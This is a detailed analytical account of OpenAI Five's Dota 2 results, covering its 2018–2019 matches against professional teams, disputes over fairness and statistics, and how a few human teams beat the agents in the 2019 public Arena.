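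An equilibrium can also be bad for the team. With three pennies, suppose both teammates always show heads and the opponent always shows tails. The team wins nothing, and neither teammate can change this alone, because all three pennies have to match for the team to win. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) proves that the worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse for a team than the team-maxmin one. OpenAI Five's shared parameters may have helped it avoid bad equilibria, since one update could change the play of all five heroes together.

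A policy that falls short of equilibrium can have a weakness that goes unnoticed for a long time. If a player of matching pennies shows heads 60 per cent of the time, an opponent who tosses a fair coin only breaks even. An opponent who notices the habit can always show tails and win 60 per cent of the rounds. If the policy is frozen, the opponent can keep this advantage for as long as they play.

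### How many conventions Dota 2 requires

The argument about teammates also has a weak premise, because it assumes that success in Dota 2 depends on arbitrary choices, as it does in the Left–Right game, and much of Dota 2 may not work that way. Suppose that choosing Right together pays only 0.5 instead of 1. Left is then better whenever the partner's chance of choosing it is above one-third, so runs that start near even odds all end at Left. A sensible human would probably choose Left too. Many decisions in Dota 2 resemble this version of the game. Humans and agents both have reason to advance behind their creeps and to retreat when the enemy has more heroes nearby, and they can learn this without ever playing together.

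According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), self-play fails in games where good self-play policies have little in common with policies that suit a stranger. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners, so a hint that two players interpret differently is very damaging. In a simulated kitchen, the agents in *OvercookedV2* (2025) came to use an ingredient on a counter as a signal, which unfamiliar partners did not understand. Dota 2 teammates have less to signal because they share the same view of the map, and differences between their heroes' abilities often settle who should do what, but they cannot see one another's intentions.

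A misunderstanding also doesn't have to decide a Dota 2 game, whereas a single mismatch in the Left–Right game loses the players the whole payoff. A human who sees an agent attack unexpectedly can still join a second later, though that delay may matter in a fight.

### Predictions for the public games

If OpenAI Five played close to an equilibrium, it should win at least about half its games against any human team under the same rules, even one with an unusual style or one that had studied its play. If it had a serious weakness, most teams would probably still lose because they would not know about it. Its defeats would come mostly from a few teams that had found a way to exploit the weakness and could repeat it. A short match is weak evidence either way, because a team evenly matched with its opponent wins two games in a row a quarter of the time.

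Results from mixed teams are harder to interpret. If a mixed team plays worse than five agents, the human may simply be a weaker player. If both teams are mixed, one of them wins however badly they coordinate. The convention argument predicts a more specific failure, in which a human and an agent each do something that would work with their usual teammates but not together. It also predicts that people will do better with the agents after a few games. In the Left–Right game, a person who scores 0 with a partner that always chooses Right only has to switch. If Dota 2 requires few conventions, such failures should be rare even in a person's first game with the agents, and experience with them should matter much less than general skill.

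## Staged matches against professional teams

Between August 2018 and April 2019, OpenAI Five played 20 games against professional teams and other invited players. It won three of the first eight and all of the last twelve. The table below follows Berner and colleagues' list of matches and gives each game's length in minutes and seconds.

| Date | Opponent | Games won | Games lost | Dota 2 version | Choice of heroes |
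|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark team | 21:38, 24:56 | 35:47 | 7.16 | Draft; the audience chose the agents' heroes in the lost game |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 17:00 | 48:46, 38:55 | 7.16 | Draft |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | None | 52:29 | 7.19 | Set in advance |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | None | 45:44 | 7.19 | Set in advance |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 48:57, 48:16, 31:33 | None | 7.19 | Set in advance for two games, then a draft |
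| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 24:29, 25:08, 27:36, 25:30 | None | 7.19 and 7.20 | Set in advance, then a draft, then two games with the same heroes on both teams |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 17:11, 31:33, 28:16 | None | 7.20d | Draft |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 38:18, 20:51 | None | 7.21d | Draft |

All five defeats lasted more than 35 minutes, while the three wins from August 2018 took less than 25. Berner and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the early agents, which won quickly if they gained an early advantage from group fights but had no way to recover once they fell behind.

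The pattern is only suggestive, though. The human team surrendered in all three of those wins, whereas the agents kept playing in hopeless positions, which made their defeats longer. The rules and the version of the game also changed between matches. Some of the times may be wrong, since Berner and colleagues give 31:33 for three games in different months, including one against audience members in June 2018.

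### The defeats of August 2018

The Benchmark team consisted of Blitz, Capitalist, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander, whom OpenAI placed at the 99.95th percentile of players. Before they played, five volunteers from the audience lost to the agents within 14 minutes.

At this event OpenAI first showed how the system chose its heroes. An extra output of the network predicted, from an agent's memory, whether its team would win. During training, the program compared each prediction with the result of the self-play game if the 30-second segment of play reached the end of the game. Most segments ended long before that, so the program used the network's own prediction at the end of the segment instead. For the draft, OpenAI applied this output to the first moment of a game for every possible pair of teams, about 11 million with the 18 heroes then available. On each turn, the drafting program picked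 the hero that gave it the highest predicted chance of winning, assuming the opponents then made their best choices.

These estimates came from games between copies of OpenAI Five. An estimate of 95 per cent meant that copies with one set of heroes would beat copies with the other set about 95 per cent of the time. It did not depend on how well the humans played.

After the draft for the first Benchmark game, the agents' estimated chance of winning was 95 per cent, although human observers thought the teams were about even. Before the second game it was 76.2 per cent. The agents won both. For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose the agents' heroes, and the audience deliberately picked a bad combination. The estimate started at 2.9 per cent and rose as high as 17 per cent, but the agents lost. The opponents were the same five people, so the heroes probably accounted for much of the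 difference in results, though one game is not enough to tell how much.

Four days later, the agents won their first private game against Team Secret in 17 minutes and then lost two. They drafted their own heroes this time and still had the five invulnerable couriers.

The agents no longer had those couriers at The International, and a third party chose the heroes for both sides. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes both games as close and says the agents had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes. paiN Gaming started strongly, the agents recovered some ground, and paiN then won with a series of coordinated strategic attacks. OpenAI did not blame the change of courier for the defeats. The games against Team Secret support that judgement, because the agents lost twice to that top team while they still had the old couriers.

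OpenAI thought the system needed more training, bug fixes and fewer scripted decisions. Berner and colleagues at OpenAI recall that they also took risks in the final days before the event. They repeatedly changed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, hoping for a sudden improvement. They later concluded that people under time pressure choose such settings badly.

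### What changed before the next matches

In October 2018, the agents beat Team Lithium twice with the line-ups from The International, on the same version of the game. Both games lasted more than 48 minutes. They were the closest to a repeat of the August games, and they show that the agents could by then beat professionals in a long game. But Lithium was a different opponent, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agents had improved.

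OpenAI attributed the later success against OG to using about eight times as much training compute. The agents' experience grew from about 10,000 years of play to 45,000. The version from the Finals won 99.9 per cent of its games against the version from The International. OpenAI noted that the comparison favoured the newer version, because the games used the current rules and the older version had trained under earlier ones.

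The comparison between August and April cannot isolate the effect of longer training, because OpenAI also changed the system in between. On 26 August 2018, three days after the second defeat at The International, it doubled the size of the network's memory, which raised the number of parameters from about 44 million to 157 million. It later added new observations and items, and in December it gave the policy control of buyback.

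After the Arena, OpenAI trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch. According to Berner and colleagues, it surpassed the final OpenAI Five with only about a fifth of the compute. By OpenAI's figures, that was roughly one and a half times what the version at The International had used. Rerun had the larger network and the final code from the beginning, so those improvements probably account for a good part of OpenAI Five's progress after August.

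### The first game against OG

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the audience at the Finals that OG was "simply on another level" compared with earlier opponents (Brockman, in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*). The match was a best of three.

Before the draft, OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 52.8 per cent, because it rated its side of the map as slightly better. OG's first pick raised the estimate to 65.1 per cent, because the system rated another hero as stronger. It also rated OG's second and third picks as mistakes and the last two as correct. According to the games news site Player.One (2019), OpenAI Five played Sniper, Gyrocopter, Crystal Maiden, Death Prophet and Sven, and OG played Earthshaker, Witch Doctor, Viper, Shadow Fiend and Riki.

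These estimates depended on how well the agents themselves could play each hero. The agents rated Earthshaker low, for example, because they had trouble aiming Fissure, an ability that blocks a path across the ground. Professionals can aim it well, and OG chose Earthshaker in both games, so the program may have underrated OG's lineup.

WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG built its line-up to exploit OpenAI Five's suspected weaknesses against early surprise attacks and unpredictable play. Topson played Riki, a hero who can become invisible, in the middle lane, an unusual position for that hero. Ceb used Viper to kill OpenAI Five's creeps before they could reach the front of the lane, where they would have shielded its heroes from tower fire.

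According to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019), the agents stunned and killed an OG hero within ten seconds of the start. Within minutes they announced an 80 per cent chance of winning. At about minute 5, OG killed three of their heroes in close succession, and the estimate fell. Player.One describes losses in the top lane, where the agents had sent Gyrocopter and Sven together, and says they then brought in Crystal Maiden to help.

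The agents also used buyback, which spends gold to revive a hero immediately, early in the game. Human players rarely do this because they prefer to spend the gold on items and save buyback for when a death could lose them the game. Brockman wrote during the match that he had seen the same thing in test games: "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose". Dotabuff, a Dota 2 statistics and analysis site, says that from about level nine the agents revived most heroes immediately and sent them back to collect gold and experience, which may have helped the team stay ahead in experience and always have enough heroes for a fight. Player.One credits the buybacks with turning the game, but nobody has tested how the agents would have done without them. Irpan wrote after the match that early buybacks might be valuable or might just be a strange habit of an otherwise strong team.

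At minute 18, OG had a slight lead in kills, 19 to 16. The agents then killed three OG heroes in a row, gathered all five of their own in the middle lane and advanced together. A message in the game's chat put the agents' chance of winning above 95 per cent. *The OpenAI Five*, a feature article, describes the audience laughing in surprise while two commentators agreed that the game still looked even. OG conceded 20 minutes later, at 38:18.

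The victory is weak evidence for the estimated 95 per cent chance of winning, because the agents could also have won with a 60 per cent chance. Checking the estimate would require many games from similar positions. The commentators may have misjudged the state of the game, or the estimate may have been too high for agents playing humans instead of copies of themselves.

OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, said afterwards that he had thought the game was won. He still believed that OG only had to split the agents up and exploit their flaws. The agents did react to OG's movements. In one attack on a tower, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden retreated when OG's heroes arrived. The network's predicted probability that the two would help destroy the tower rose as they attacked and fell back to zero as they left. Their creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later anyway.

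### The second game, and a reported third

For the second game, the agents kept Gyrocopter, Sven and Crystal Maiden and added Witch Doctor and Viper. OG took Earthshaker, Sniper, Death Prophet, Slark and Lion. The writer gwern, who took notes that day, recorded the agents' estimated chance of winning as about 60 per cent after this draft, down from 70 per cent after the first game's draft. By that measure OG had drafted better than in the first game, but it lost its first towers within about ten minutes. The agents began destroying OG's barracks at minute 17 and won at 20:51. WIN.gg suggests that OG's untested tactics might partly explain its first defeat, but not its second.

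Dotabuff reviewed recordings of the two games and found several differences from professional play. The agents moved heroes between lanes as soon as one of them reached about level three, looking for a place where three could attack two. They shared gold and experience more evenly than human teams do, so every hero was useful in fights for the first 15 to 20 minutes. OG had only two games to find a response to this style.

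James writes in the press report *Watch pro Dota 2 players take on an AI team* that the agents won the first two games against OG and lost a third. This is almost certainly a mistake. Berner and colleagues list two games and give the result as 2–0, as do Player.One and the esports journalist Ramadani in *OpenAI next TI champions?*. A best-of-three match also ends once a team has won twice. James may have confused the match with the Benchmark, where the humans did win a third game. After OG's defeat, the Finals continued with the show match between mixed teams.

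### Was the match fair?

Critics objected to how much the agents could see, how fast and precisely they could act, and how little of the full game they had to play.

Berner and colleagues write that the fog of war hid enemy units from the agents as it did from humans, and that for a hidden enemy hero the network received only what it had last observed. This contradicts The Register's report that the agents could see the whole map. The agents' advantage in information was the program interface, which OpenAI did not consider a significant source of bias.

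In the earliest matches, the Benchmark and the one against Team Secret, the agents may have had information that a human could not obtain. In their list of changes to the system, Berner and colleagues record that on 18 August 2018 OpenAI removed some observations they label "cheating" but don't describe. The match with OG took place eight months later, so this doesn't affect it.

The agents' reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds because they observed only every fourth frame and the game ran for another four frames while the network computed a response. An agent could therefore respond five to eight frames after an event, or 167 to 267 milliseconds. Irpan thought the agents' reactions looked more believable than in 2018 and guessed that OpenAI had built in a delay.

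Even with equal reaction times, humans could not have calculated as precisely as the agents. Dotabuff attributes most of the agents' success to correct split-second decisions, such as attacking the same target together or judging how long a hero could survive. WIN.gg describes their heroes repeatedly surviving fights with almost no health left. The victory over OG is therefore better evidence of skill in fights than of superior long-term strategy. gwern pointed out on the day of the match that the agents never fell far enough behind to show whether they had overcome their earlier trouble with long games. The private games against Lithium suggest that they had made some progress.

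The objection to the small pool of heroes is harder to dismiss. A commenter in the discussion of gwern's notes argued that it lacked the heroes who are best at split-pushing, which means attacking several parts of the map while avoiding a full team fight. If the commenter was right, the restriction removed one of the main defences against OpenAI Five's usual strategy of advancing as a group. The agents had also trained almost entirely on the 17-hero version of the game. Another commenter pointed out that professionals had little reason to practise it, since no tournament used it.

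OpenAI replied that it had tried to add more heroes and believed the difficulties were solvable. It had also given up the extra couriers in response to earlier criticism. But its belief about the full game remained untested, and the result against OG applies only to the restricted version.

Reports disagree about some of the smaller restrictions. Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* lists Bottle and Divine Rapier among the items banned from the match. Berner and colleagues do not list them as banned, and say both were added in autumn 2018. OpenAI may have banned them for this event even though the agents could use them, or Upcomer may have repeated an older list.

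OG's form is another reason for caution. The team had won The International in August 2018 but then took a long break from competition. Irpan cites a ranking that placed it about 11th in the world at the time of the match, while Dot Esports puts it 27th in the season's official standings. Ramadani thought the players seemed to be having fun, and a commenter on gwern's notes doubted that they were taking the games seriously. Irpan did not think the ranking mattered much, because the agents had already beaten several professional teams and he expected that with more training they would also have beaten the teams ranked above OG.

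### How much a few games can show

A simple calculation supports part of Irpan's view. If the agents had the same chance *p* of winning each game after August 2018, and the games were independent, the probability of twelve wins in a row would be p¹², which is below 5 per cent for any *p* under about 0.78. Agents only slightly better than their opponents would therefore have been unlikely to win all twelve. The two wins against OG are much weaker evidence by themselves, since a team with a 25 per cent chance in each game would win both about 6 per cent of the time. The opponents, rules and agents varied, so 0.78 is only a rough guide, but the twelve wins are good evidence that the later versions could beat professional teams under the rules used.

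The matches reveal much less about whether the agents had an exploitable weakness. If one professional team in 20 knew a reliable way to win, there would be about an 81 per cent chance (0.95⁴) that none of the four teams OpenAI Five played after August 2018 knew one. OpenAI also selected the opponents, and each team played only two to four games, which left little time to find a weakness and practise using it. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that beating the world champions does not prove that a system can handle everything human players might try.

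In an interview after the match, Sundstein said that OG would certainly win at least one game out of five, more if they played ten, and would start to win very reliably with 50 games. Irpan reports that Sundstein later pointed to a specific weakness in how the agents dealt with vision. OG had no time to test this in a two-game match. Five days after the match, OpenAI opened the Arena to find out whether the public could beat the agents repeatedly.

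## Open competitive games in the Arena and how human teams won

In the Arena's competitive mode, teams of five people played against the five agents. In announcing the event, OpenAI described its research question as "to what extent OpenAI Five is exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". OpenAI already knew that people could beat its one-on-one bot with clever tricks, but it didn't know whether the five-agent system had the same weakness.

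### Entry and rules

Anyone with an account on Steam, Valve's games platform, could log in to the Arena website and request a server. Registration opened on 13 April, and OpenAI asked people to sign up early so it could provide enough capacity in each region. A public leaderboard showed the results. Players did not have to qualify, so beginners had the same access as professionals.

The event needed fairly little computing power for a system of this size. nadipity, a member of OpenAI's Dota team, opened a question-and-answer thread on Reddit during the Arena, where one of the developers explained that a game with its agents needed about 16 physical processor cores and no graphics processor. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives what appears to be the peak load, 688 simultaneous games with 1,583 players.

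The two sides drafted from the usual 17 heroes. According to Player.One (2019), neither side could ban heroes, which professional teams do to deny opponents their best picks. The developers had filled the unused ban slots with heroes from outside the pool, whose initials spelled OPENAI. Players could not buy the recipes for the excluded items, but they could buy the components.

A human team could leave a game at any point and request another, whereas the agents never gave up.

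### One version for the whole weekend

The agents in the Arena did not learn from their human opponents, although the training run continued until 22 April, the day after the Arena closed. David Farhi, one of the developers, explained in nadipity's thread that the team had exported a frozen copy of the policy a few days earlier, while the original kept training against itself on other machines. He thought the team would probably not replace the copy during the event, because a few more days of training made too little difference to justify the technical risk.

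His "probably" does not rule out a late replacement, but WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* also reports that everyone played the same version and that teams repeated whatever worked. A team that found a weakness on Friday could therefore expect it to still be there on Sunday.

Farhi added that games against humans would have had almost no effect on training. OpenAI's usual method would have averaged them with millions of self-play games, and the Arena had so far produced less play than training generated in about one minute. To learn from a rare human strategy, the agents would have needed a method that gave those few games much more weight.

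### What the 99.4 per cent measures

Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. The agents won 7,215 (99.4 per cent) and lost 42. In 3,140 of the agents' wins, the humans had abandoned the game. They explain that people often left when they were losing, and some left straight after an unfavourable draft. A small number probably left for technical or personal reasons.

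| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Games won by the agents | 7,215 of 7,257 | 99.4% |
| Completed games won by the agents | 4,075 of 4,117 | 99.0% |
| Teams that never won, if 29 teams won | 3,164 of 3,193 | 99.1% |
| Teams that never won, if 22 teams won | 3,171 of 3,193 | 99.3% |

Leaving out the abandoned games raises the humans' share of wins from about 1 in 173 to 1 in 98. Neither rate is exact. Excluding abandoned games overstates the humans' success, because most teams that gave up would have lost. But a team that left after the draft had not yet played, so counting that game as a defeat does not reflect how well the agents fought or defended. The number of completed games also better measures how thoroughly the public tested the agents, since a team that left early had little chance to find a weakness.

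Many reports wrongly describe the 99.4 per cent as a share of people rather than games. Engadget wrote in *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) that the agents beat that share of "all challengers". GamesBeat uses "players" in its headline and pairs the 99.4 per cent with the 4,075 completed wins, for which the correct rate is 99.0. Even Berner and colleagues write in one place that OpenAI Five defeated 99.4 per cent of human players, though elsewhere they correctly call it a share of games. WIN.gg reports 7,215 defeated teams and 42 winning ones, but these figures count games, and many teams played several.

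The win rate also excludes the roughly 35,000 games people played in the cooperative mode. GamesBeat combines the two modes into a total of 42,729 games just before it gives the win rate.

### How many teams and players

Reports also disagree about the number of winning teams. Berner and colleagues give 29, while Player.One and The Verge's *Feeble humans prove no match for OpenAI’s Dota 2 gods* give 22. These counts can be checked against the reported winning streaks. GamesBeat reports that one team won ten games in a row, three teams won three, and four won two.

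The winning streaks GamesBeat reported fit a total of 22 winning teams but not 29. After the ten-game streak, 32 wins remain for the other teams. If 29 teams won, the other 28 would have only four wins beyond one each, but three teams with three wins apiece would already need six. If 22 teams won, the other 21 would have eleven wins beyond one each, and GamesBeat's streaks use ten of those.

GamesBeat also reports 115 winning players. Twenty-two separate teams of five would have 110 members, and 29 would have 145. Berner and colleagues may have counted a team again when it changed a member, which would explain their higher number, but they don't define a team. WIN.gg mentions only two teams with streaks of three or more, which would be compatible with 29 teams. All reports that describe the streaks agree on the longest one, and the total of 42 wins is the same either way.

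Sources disagree on how many people played. On 22 April OpenAI tweeted a total of 30,937, which Engadget and Player.One repeat, but GamesBeat and Berner et al. give 39,356. WIN.gg reports 15,019 players in the competitive mode and 18,689 in the cooperative mode. Those add up to 33,708, which could be consistent with the lower total if about 2,800 people played both modes, but is too small for the higher one.

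OpenAI's figure for the time spent playing, 10.7 years or about 94,000 hours, slightly favours the higher total of 39,356 people. That would be 2.4 hours each, close to the average of two and a half hours in GamesBeat's report, while 30,937 people would have averaged three hours. The figure must count each participant's time separately, because dividing it among all the games of both modes would give more than two hours a game, which is too long.

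Whichever total is right, only a minority played against the agents. If WIN.gg's count for the competitive mode is roughly correct, the 115 winners were about 0.8 per cent of the people who tried. Clayton's headline, *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot*, was therefore probably true, even though the article's figure of 99.4 per cent refers to games rather than players.

### The first human wins

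The agents won the first 458 games and lost game 459, six hours and nine minutes after the Arena opened, according to GamesBeat. The news site ONE Esports credits the first human win to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, which won in 45 minutes with 34 kills to the agents' 24. The site mentions allegations that the human players cheated, but gives no details and does not report whether anyone confirmed them.

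The game had 58 kills, more than one a minute, and Alpha Red made most of them. This suggests that the professional team beat OpenAI Five in ordinary fights rather than by avoiding the agents.

Player.One reports that the quickest human win took 26 minutes and 32 seconds and the longest 71 minutes, figures that seem to cover the 42 human wins. Even the quickest took far longer than the agents' fastest wins in 2018, which suggests that nobody found a trick for ending the game early.

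Humans won 27 of these games from the Radiant side of the map, in the lower left, and 15 from the Dire side opposite. That is roughly what one would expect from the map, since the developers estimated in nadipity's thread that the agents' win rate was about five percentage points higher on Radiant. They had also noticed that the agents played somewhat differently on Dire, where they put too much priority on destroying a particular outer tower. The split could also be partly chance, because there were so few games and a single team won ten of them.

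Most of the winning players held Dota 2's highest rank, Immortal. According to GamesBeat, the winners' average matchmaking rating, which the game uses to find evenly matched opponents, was 6,500. OpenAI placed a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile.

### How the ten-win team played

Player.One reports that ainodehna led the team that won ten games in a row. ONE Esports, which gives the main account of the team's method, says the team consistently split-pushed and avoided fights with the agents.

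Avoiding fights took away the agents' main strength, fighting as a group. A team that never fights can still win if it destroys buildings faster than its opponents.

The game has a rule called backdoor protection, which makes a defended building much harder to damage unless the attackers' creeps are nearby. It is meant to stop heroes from sneaking past the lanes and destroying a base on their own. ONE Esports reports that the team used this rule against the agents by "cutting" creeps, which means killing them before they could reach the buildings. The site lists the elements of the strategy but does not follow a game from start to finish. Together, they would work roughly like this:

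1. The agents gather and advance along one lane. The humans do not meet them there.
2. A human hero gets behind the agents and kills the creeps on their way to join them. The agents reach the next building without creeps, so its protection stays on and any tower there fires at their heroes.
3. Other humans advance with their own creeps along a different lane, where the buildings are vulnerable and undefended.
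4. If the agents send one or two heroes back, the humans can retreat, or fight if they have more heroes nearby. If all five agents go back, their own attack stops and the humans move to another lane.
5. When an agent comes close, a human hero turns invisible and escapes.
6. Once the buildings that shield the ancient have fallen, heroes carrying items that increase damage to buildings attack it directly.

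The exchange can favour the humans even though the agents are better at fighting, as long as the humans avoid fights. Suppose five agents need one minute to destroy a tower with their creeps and four minutes without them, while two humans with creeps need two minutes. If the humans keep cutting the agents' creeps, they take two towers in the four minutes the agents need to take one.

The strategy would also have been hard to carry out. A hero who cuts creeps behind the enemy is alone near five opponents that all attack the same target within a fraction of a second. If two or three humans die, the agents can advance almost unopposed for the next minute. The humans need to track all five agents, choose the right moment to leave, and keep this up for half an hour or more.

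The last step depended on a more basic mistake by the agents. ONE Esports writes that they did not react well enough to protect their ancient once it was exposed. Human players at any level would normally rush back to defend it, because losing the ancient ends the game.

A commenter in gwern's discussion had pointed out that the hero pool lacked mobile heroes. The ten wins show that a team could split-push without them, though the restriction may still have made the strategy harder. With the full pool, it might have worked for more teams, but the agents would also have trained against those heroes.

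### Why the agents defended badly

The most plausible explanation is that the agents' training opponents rarely played like this. An opponent that had also learned to win large fights had little reason to avoid them for a whole game, so the agents would have had little practice against this strategy. A missing penalty is an unlikely cause, because in training the agents lost reward for every tower the enemy destroyed and for losing the game.

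The developers' answers on Reddit support this only in part. When asked in nadipity's thread whether the agents could learn anything besides advancing as five, Susan Zhang replied that nobody had programmed this strategy and that the agents could learn others. Another user suggested that training, which changes a policy in small steps, might not be able to get from group attacks to split-pushing. Zhang answered that nobody could really tell how far apart two such strategies were in the network's parameters. A plan that looks completely different to a human may need only a small change in the probabilities of the agent's actions.

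Contrary to the usual criticism, Przemysław Dębiak, another developer, thought the agents attacked as a group too little for games against humans. They had trained against copies of themselves that defended extremely well against such attacks, so they learned to underestimate how much they would gain by attacking human teams this way. Even if he was right about ordinary teams, the agents' main strategy could still fail against a team that refused to defend in the usual way.

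A user who had watched humans win thought the agents reacted only to what they could see. They did not seem to guess that missing enemies were preparing an ambush, or to set a trap for a hero who kept returning to the same lane. The developers said the agents did make plans. Jonathan Raiman pointed to the network's predictions, which showed heroes committing to particular towers 60 to 90 seconds ahead.

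Training does limit how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. A reward counts for less the later it comes, and Berner and colleagues summarise this with a horizon:

H = T / (1 − γ)

*T* is the time between two decisions, 0.133 seconds, and γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each decision it is delayed. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is about 180 seconds, and a reward two minutes away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. When Berner and colleagues continued an agent's training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, it won more games than before. A short horizon could therefore have made the agents worse at countering a plan that takes half an hour. But it doesn't easily explain why they left the ancient undefended, because by then they were moments from losing.

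A limit on the observations may also have contributed. Raiman wrote that the interface included only a fixed number of units, so on a crowded map the network received only those closest to the agents' heroes. During a split push, the observations might have left out a distant wave of creeps heading for an undefended tower. This explanation is speculative, and Raiman did not connect the limit with any of the defeats. The limit probably mattered less for enemy heroes, which the network tracked separately.

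Zhang said that the team would watch the lost games for anything unusual, but Berner and colleagues give only the totals for the Arena and do not explain how OpenAI Five lost any of the 42 games. There is good evidence that the most successful human team split-pushed, but still no tested explanation for why OpenAI Five failed to respond.

### Other weaknesses

Players and developers described many smaller mistakes. Some are known to have happened because the agents lacked an input or because a script made the decision.

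Shrapnel and Fissure are two examples of missing inputs. Shrapnel, an ability of the hero Sniper, damages enemies in a circle on the ground, and Fissure is Earthshaker's barrier. A commenter in nadipity's thread explained that the agents did not receive the position of either. They would walk into Shrapnel and leave only after losing health, and they could detect a Fissure only when a hero failed to move as intended. Zhang agreed and said that the team had overlooked some observations. An enemy could use these abilities to hinder the agents in every game, and further training could not have supplied the missing information.

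Scripted decisions caused other problems. Brockman called the scripted components "a clear weakness that won't change with training", according to ONE Esports. OpenAI had tried letting the agents learn which items to keep ready for use, but they did no better than the script. When training became unstable in the weeks before the Finals, the developers suspected some of the newly added actions and went back to an earlier saved version, which removed the learned item control and other recent changes. Experiments with letting the agents choose their own purchases looked promising, but the team ran out of time. The public therefore played against a version with more hand-written rules than OpenAI had wanted.

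The agents' most noticeable oddity was how they placed wards. They sometimes put four in the same spot, where one would have revealed almost as much. Zhang theorized that they dropped wards to free space for more valuable items. nadipity gave a similar explanation, but attributed the behavior partly to the script that decided when to buy wards, since a hero that received an item it had no use for would often use it up immediately. Dębiak called the wards a mystery and thought the agents had placed them much better at the Benchmark in August 2018.

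The developers also did not know why the agents sometimes left one creep alive in a neutral camp. Killing the last creep lets the camp refill with new ones to kill for gold, if the camp is empty at the right moment. nadipity thought the agents might not have worked out these rules. Dębiak added that in a project of this size it was hard to tell whether a skill was difficult for the agents to learn or the developers had made an error.

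Invisibility mattered more, because the ten-win team relied on it. Brockman counted dealing with it among the things the agents could still learn, but scripted item buying may have made the problem worse. Teams in Dota 2 reveal invisible heroes mostly with items they have to buy and then use in the right place, and the agents did not control the buying. Even an agent that had learned the right response might not have had the item when it was needed.

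Human teams could not necessarily exploit the agents' bad wards and wasted creeps. The agents lost some information and gold through these flaws in every game and still won more than 99 per cent of the time. To win by exploiting such a flaw, a human team needed a plan that used it to destroy buildings, and only the team that won ten games is known to have had one that worked repeatedly.

### Were there easy exploits?

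After the event, Brockman told GamesBeat that the whole internet had tried to break OpenAI Five and that players had worked together to catalogue its weaknesses. He said nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". This made him more confident that OpenAI could make future systems robust and hard to subvert.

The ten-game streak shows that at least one team could beat the agents reliably, though it does not disprove his claim about easy exploits. The probability of ten straight wins is below 5 per cent unless the team had at least a 0.74 chance of winning each game. This estimate is a little generous to the team, because people noticed the streak only after it had happened. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, since a team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, and very few teams in the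 Arena came close to even.

The overall win rate could not have revealed this. If team *i* plays nᵢ games with a chance wᵢ of winning each, the expected share of human wins is

Σ nᵢwᵢ / Σ nᵢ

which is an average over everybody who played. Whether someone can exploit the agents depends on the largest wᵢ, and a single team has almost no influence on the average. The ten wins lowered the agents' rate by only 0.14 percentage points. If nobody else had won a game, the headline would have been 99.9 per cent, and the agents would have been just as exploitable.

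Brockman's word "easy" matters because the split-pushing strategy required five people to coordinate for a long time without being caught. By contrast, a single player could exploit the weaknesses of the 2017 one-on-one bot, such as the creep chase that OpenAI described, without outfighting it.

The pace of wins during the event offers some support for Brockman. Players discussed the agents' weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, and some streamed their games, so a simple recipe for winning should have spread and produced a rush of wins towards the end. The rate of new winning teams doesn't suggest one. According to WIN.gg, three teams had won after the first 1,000 games. If 22 teams won in total, the remaining 6,257 games added 19, or about three new winning teams per 1,000 games. If 29 teams won, the rate was about four.

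However, the evidence is weaker than it seems, because it is unclear when the ten-win team played, how widely its method was known before the Arena closed, and how many teams tried split-pushing and failed. If the streak came on the last day, other teams had no time to copy the method. OpenAI could have measured how much skill the strategy required by explaining it to ordinary teams, letting them practise, and counting their wins, but there is no record of such a test.

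Four days of play cannot support Brockman's broader conclusion that the public catalogued "every weakness", because people found only those they happened to notice. In other games, researchers have since trained programs specifically to search for such weaknesses, which is much more thorough than waiting for volunteers to find them.

gwern had proposed a stricter standard in advance. If players around the world worked together and could neither force the agents into long games nor beat them with a cheap trick, one could safely conclude that the system was very good. The public did force some long games and won them. By that standard the result is mixed, although 42 wins in more than 7,000 games still mean that the agents were much stronger than almost everyone they met.

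### Who came, and how long they practised

Before the Arena, Irpan (2019) predicted that someone would find an exploit that the agents could not handle, and expected the number of people trying to matter more than their skill. Players did find a repeatable strategy, but the winners' ratings suggest that skill mattered a great deal. If a strategy requires professional execution, average players cannot make up for their lack of skill by trying more times.

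Irpan also expected every professional team to try, because a team that could beat the agents consistently would get free publicity and a team that lost could keep quiet. OpenAI counted every game, whether or not the players mentioned it, but the descriptions of how people won come from teams whose success attracted attention, so strategies that looked good and failed are mostly missing. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the team needed split-pushing to get its ten wins or was good enough to win in other ways too.

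The totals also combine players of very different ability. A Reddit user asked for the win rate at each skill level, and Dębiak replied that OpenAI had no data beyond what was public. The agents' win rate against the best teams could be much lower than their overall rate of 99.4 per cent. It is also not known how many professional teams took part. If only a few did, the Arena mainly tested the agents against amateurs, whom they had been beating since 2018.

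Most teams had little practice against OpenAI Five. The 3,193 teams played an average of 2.3 competitive games each, including games they abandoned. In two games, a team can see that the agents are strong but can hardly try a plan, find out why it failed and improve it.

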